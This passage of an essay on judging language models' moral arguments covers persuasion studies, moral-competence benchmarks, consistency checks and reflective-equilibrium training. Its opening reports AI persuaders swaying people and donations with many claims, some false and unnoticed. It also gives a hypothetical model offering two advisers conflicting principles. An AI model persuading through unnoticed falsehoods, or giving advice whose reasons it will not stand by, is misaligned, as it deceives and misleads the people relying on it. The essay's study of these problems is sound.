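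The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation. When limited to human writing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

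In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These results don't show whether the premises people heard were enough to establish that they ought to give.

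More facts can be more reason to change one's mind, if they are true and relevant. The study didn't measure whether people notice insufficient support, because a false claim is a fault in a premise, not in the link between premises and conclusion. But people changed their minds without noticing a fault as large as false claims, and it would be surprising if they were much better at noticing insufficient support.

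Suppose a grader thinks an argument has a 50 per cent chance of being sufficient, and that readers are convinced by 60 per cent of sufficient arguments and 50 per cent of insufficient ones. Learning that a reader was convinced should raise her confidence that the argument is sufficient to only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent. A hundred convinced readers would add little further evidence if they were all responding to the same fluent style.

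### Tests that look across cases

Several philosophers think that even careful marking of single responses misses what matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, and predicting those answers wouldn't make it good at mathematics.

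Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a programme of better tests in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them teaches, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if those answers are also based on the considerations that matter.

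They propose testing for competence by changing the details of a case one at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so adding the party should change the answer. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday shouldn't. They also want to vary the wording and format of the question, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Such a test scores a pattern across cases, which a single text can't show. Someone also still has to decide which details matter, and that is much harder for the distance between a donor and a refugee than for the day of the week.

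In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked directly for contradictions. They asked three fairly small models to judge scenarios by the standards of one school of ethics at a time, with three versions of the question for each scenario. They then used other models and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements, and compared the answers in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78 per cent, depending on the scenario and the school.

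The higher figures are striking, but they may include some reasonable changes of judgement. The three questions about each scenario differed in style and in the moral tensions they emphasised, and Dancy would say that a small difference between cases can change how a consideration counts. Larger models may also do better.

### Two good arguments that don't fit together

A model can contradict itself in a way that neither a grade for each text nor a comparison of its verdicts would reveal. Suppose a health official asks a model how to spend £1 million. The choice is between vaccines that would save 40 children and a drug that would save two patients with a rare disease. The model replies:

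1. A public body ought always to spend its money where it will save the most lives.
2. The vaccines would save more lives than anything else the health service could buy with this money.
3. So the health service ought to spend the money on the vaccines.

It adds that the two patients matter as much as anyone else, but so does each of the 40 children.

The next day, an official in another department asks the same model whether to continue a £1 million rescue of a trapped miner. The money could pay for road barriers that would save five lives. The model replies:

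1. A public body ought never to leave an identified person to die in order to save more lives elsewhere.
2. Stopping the rescue to pay for the barriers would be leaving the miner, an identified person, to die in order to save more lives elsewhere.
3. So the government ought not to stop the rescue to pay for the barriers.

It adds that the road users matter too, but that people who do dangerous work need to know rescuers won't give up on them.

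A grader who sees only one of these texts has good reason to pass it. Each argument is valid, has only relevant premises, and answers an obvious objection, and each principle has respectable defenders. But the principle about saving the most lives implies that the government should abandon the miner and build the barriers, while the principle about identified people implies that the health service mustn't abandon the two patients for the sake of the children, so at least one of the principles is false. If the grader marked the texts separately and was 60 per cent confident of each principle, her marks were inconsistent, because her confidence in two claims that can't both be true shouldn't add up to more than 100 per cent.

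The two conclusions are compatible. Many people would buy the vaccines and also rescue the miner. A grader who compared only the model's verdicts across cases would find nothing wrong here, so the grader must also compare the model's reasons to find this kind of conflict.

The model could remove the contradiction by weakening both principles, saying that saving more lives is a strong reason to do something and that an identified person's being in danger is another. Both claims can be true, but the arguments are then no longer valid, and the grader can ask why saving more lives matters more in the hospital while saving the identified person matters more in the mine. There may be a good answer. Perhaps a government owes something special to people who take risks at work. If the model can't give any answer, the grader has learned something she couldn't have learned from either text.

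A reader may also fairly ask whether one model should count as one author. A model that writes a speech for each side of a debate has done nothing wrong, just as a barrister may argue for opposite principles on behalf of two clients. The conflict matters in this example because the model was giving advice, and both officials presumably assumed it would stand by the reasons it gave.

### Four ways to grade

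A grader can assess only what the text can show: validity, relevance and replies to foreseeable objections. People agree most on criteria like these, and she can apply them without knowing whether the writer is a utilitarian or a libertarian. The main weakness is that a skilful writer can meet them without having good reasons. A model can make any argument valid by adding a premise, and it can answer as many objections as a grader is likely to think of. On Zhu and Lazar's rewritten criteria, all 13 models scored between 84 and 92, which leaves little room to distinguish good reasoning from excellent reasoning. A fail is still informative because it usually reflects a gap that anyone can see, but passes will become less informative as models improve.

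**Support relative to stated background beliefs.** A smaller companion to *MoReBench* already takes a similar approach, using 150 dilemmas, each with criteria that an expert wrote from within one of five moral theories. Models averaged 66 per cent on Kant's theory and 65 on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. As a possible explanation, Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing.

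This method would also expose the conflict between the argument for the vaccines and the one for the miner, if the grader used the same backgrounds for both texts. Bentham would accept the argument for the vaccines and reject the one for the miner, and someone who thinks that numbers never justify abandoning a person would do the reverse. No consistent set of beliefs contains both arguments' principles along with the facts of the two cases.

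But few readers hold any of these theories. A nurse with ordinary, mixed moral views learns little from hearing that an argument is good by Bentham's standards. The grader would do better to name the one or two beliefs on which the verdict depends, such as that an identified person has no stronger claim to help than an unidentified one, and let the nurse decide whether she shares them. Someone would still have to choose which beliefs to name.

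A grader can assess a model's arguments as a set by collecting many of them and looking for conflicts. This suits a hospital that is deciding whether to rely on a model for years, because the model's future arguments matter more to the hospital than any single one. But a model's arguments could be entirely consistent and still be completely wrong, like the beliefs of the man who thinks we have a duty to kill at random. A model could also avoid contradictions by never committing to a principle.

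A large set is also hard to check for consistency. A hundred arguments form 4,950 pairs, and comparing pairs can miss a contradiction among three claims. Singer's principle, the denial of his conclusion, and the claim that luxuries are insignificant can't all be true, although any two of them can. If a model expressed each in a different text, the grader would have to compare texts in groups of three to find the contradiction, and a hundred arguments form 161,700 such groups.

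A grader could assess how an argument changes a reader's considered view, which is closest to what Rawls and Daniels cared about. The grader could ask a reader to write down her judgments and principles on a topic and how firmly she holds them, give her the argument, and record a week later what she has changed and why. Rechnitzer did something similar for Thomson, using Thomson's published work. None of the benchmarks or rating studies described here does this for arguments by language models.

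Such a record would show whether an argument had made a reader drop a principle, qualify it, or doubt one of the premises, which a single mark can't do. But it would also measure persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues give us strong reason to expect that some of the changes would have little to do with the quality of the reasons. The grader could count only the changes that the reader can defend, but judging that defence would again mean assessing a single argument. An excellent argument may also change nothing, because the reader already accepted its conclusion for the same reasons.

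The single-text check seems the best place to start, because the other three depend on it. A grader has to work out what follows from what in an argument before she can tell what it adds to a background, whether it conflicts with another argument, or whether a reader changed her mind for a good reason.

### Reflective equilibrium inside a language model

Instead of grading a model's arguments, researchers could try to bring the model itself into reflective equilibrium, so that its arguments no longer conflict. Gregor Betz, who devised the degree of justification, tried a version of this with Kyle Richardson. Betz and Richardson (2022) compare the judgments in a language model with the votes of a group. Even if every member of a group has consistent views, the majority's views can be inconsistent. Singer's argument gives a simple case, with three people who are each consistent:

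| | Singer's principle | Luxuries are insignificant | Affluent people ought to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cal | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that has learned from millions of authors may make the same inconsistent judgments even if none of those authors contradicted themselves. As a remedy, Betz and Richardson propose a procedure, inspired by reflective equilibrium, in which a model trains itself on its own judgments. They report that this makes the judgments considerably less incoherent. But the model might still give up the wrong one of the three judgments. Presumably it would tend to keep those it was most confident of at the start, which depends on the texts it learned from.

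Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that companies already follow something like Daniels's method when they train models to behave well. People rank a model's responses, and Brophy compares these rankings to considered judgments. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own responses. Brophy thinks this falls short of reflective equilibrium as long as the principles stay fixed, because a principle should sometimes change when it conflicts with a firm judgment.

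Another difficulty with his comparison is that he lists the constitution among both the moral principles and the background theories. Daniels's independence constraint counts against this, because a constitution can't provide an independent test of itself.

Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, treat reflective equilibrium only as an analogy. Their topic is how a model acting as, say, a legal adviser balances a professional duty such as confidentiality against a general one such as preventing harm. They propose to shift that balance by training the model to maximise

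reward = α × (fit with the desired professional ethics) − β × (distance from the model's existing behaviour).

The second part resembles faithfulness in the model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun, because it penalises the system for moving away from where it started. The first part has no counterpart in reflective equilibrium, because someone has chosen the desired ethics in advance and the formula gives the system no way to detect that the choice was a mistake. As Asscher and Musolesi say, optimisation seeks the best solution to an objective already specified, while reflective equilibrium involves revising the principles and judgments themselves.

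They also say openly that the evaluator decides which balance to measure a model against. Their method needs a series of similar cases, such as ones in which a client reveals a steadily more serious threat to someone else. The evaluator can use these cases to find the point at which the model breaks confidence, but must decide separately where that point should be.

So it matters a great deal whose judgments are used. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program for medical ethics, MedEthEx, which learned from one ethicist's verdicts on a series of cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could approximate what its trainer would say. Modern systems draw on many more people, but somebody still selects them. Of the 53 experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*, 55 per cent came from the United States and 17 per cent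 from Britain, and nearly three quarters were men. Brophy says that when language models are trained, the designers do the reflecting, not the model.

A model could therefore fit its designers' considered judgments very well and still write arguments that give a particular reader little reason to change her mind. Rawls said a justification has to start from something both sides accept. If the designers think the number of people helped should determine who gets treatment and the nurse doesn't, the model's argument for the vaccines may be in equilibrium with their views but not with hers. To find out whether the argument gives her a reason, she has to ask whether she believes its first premise.
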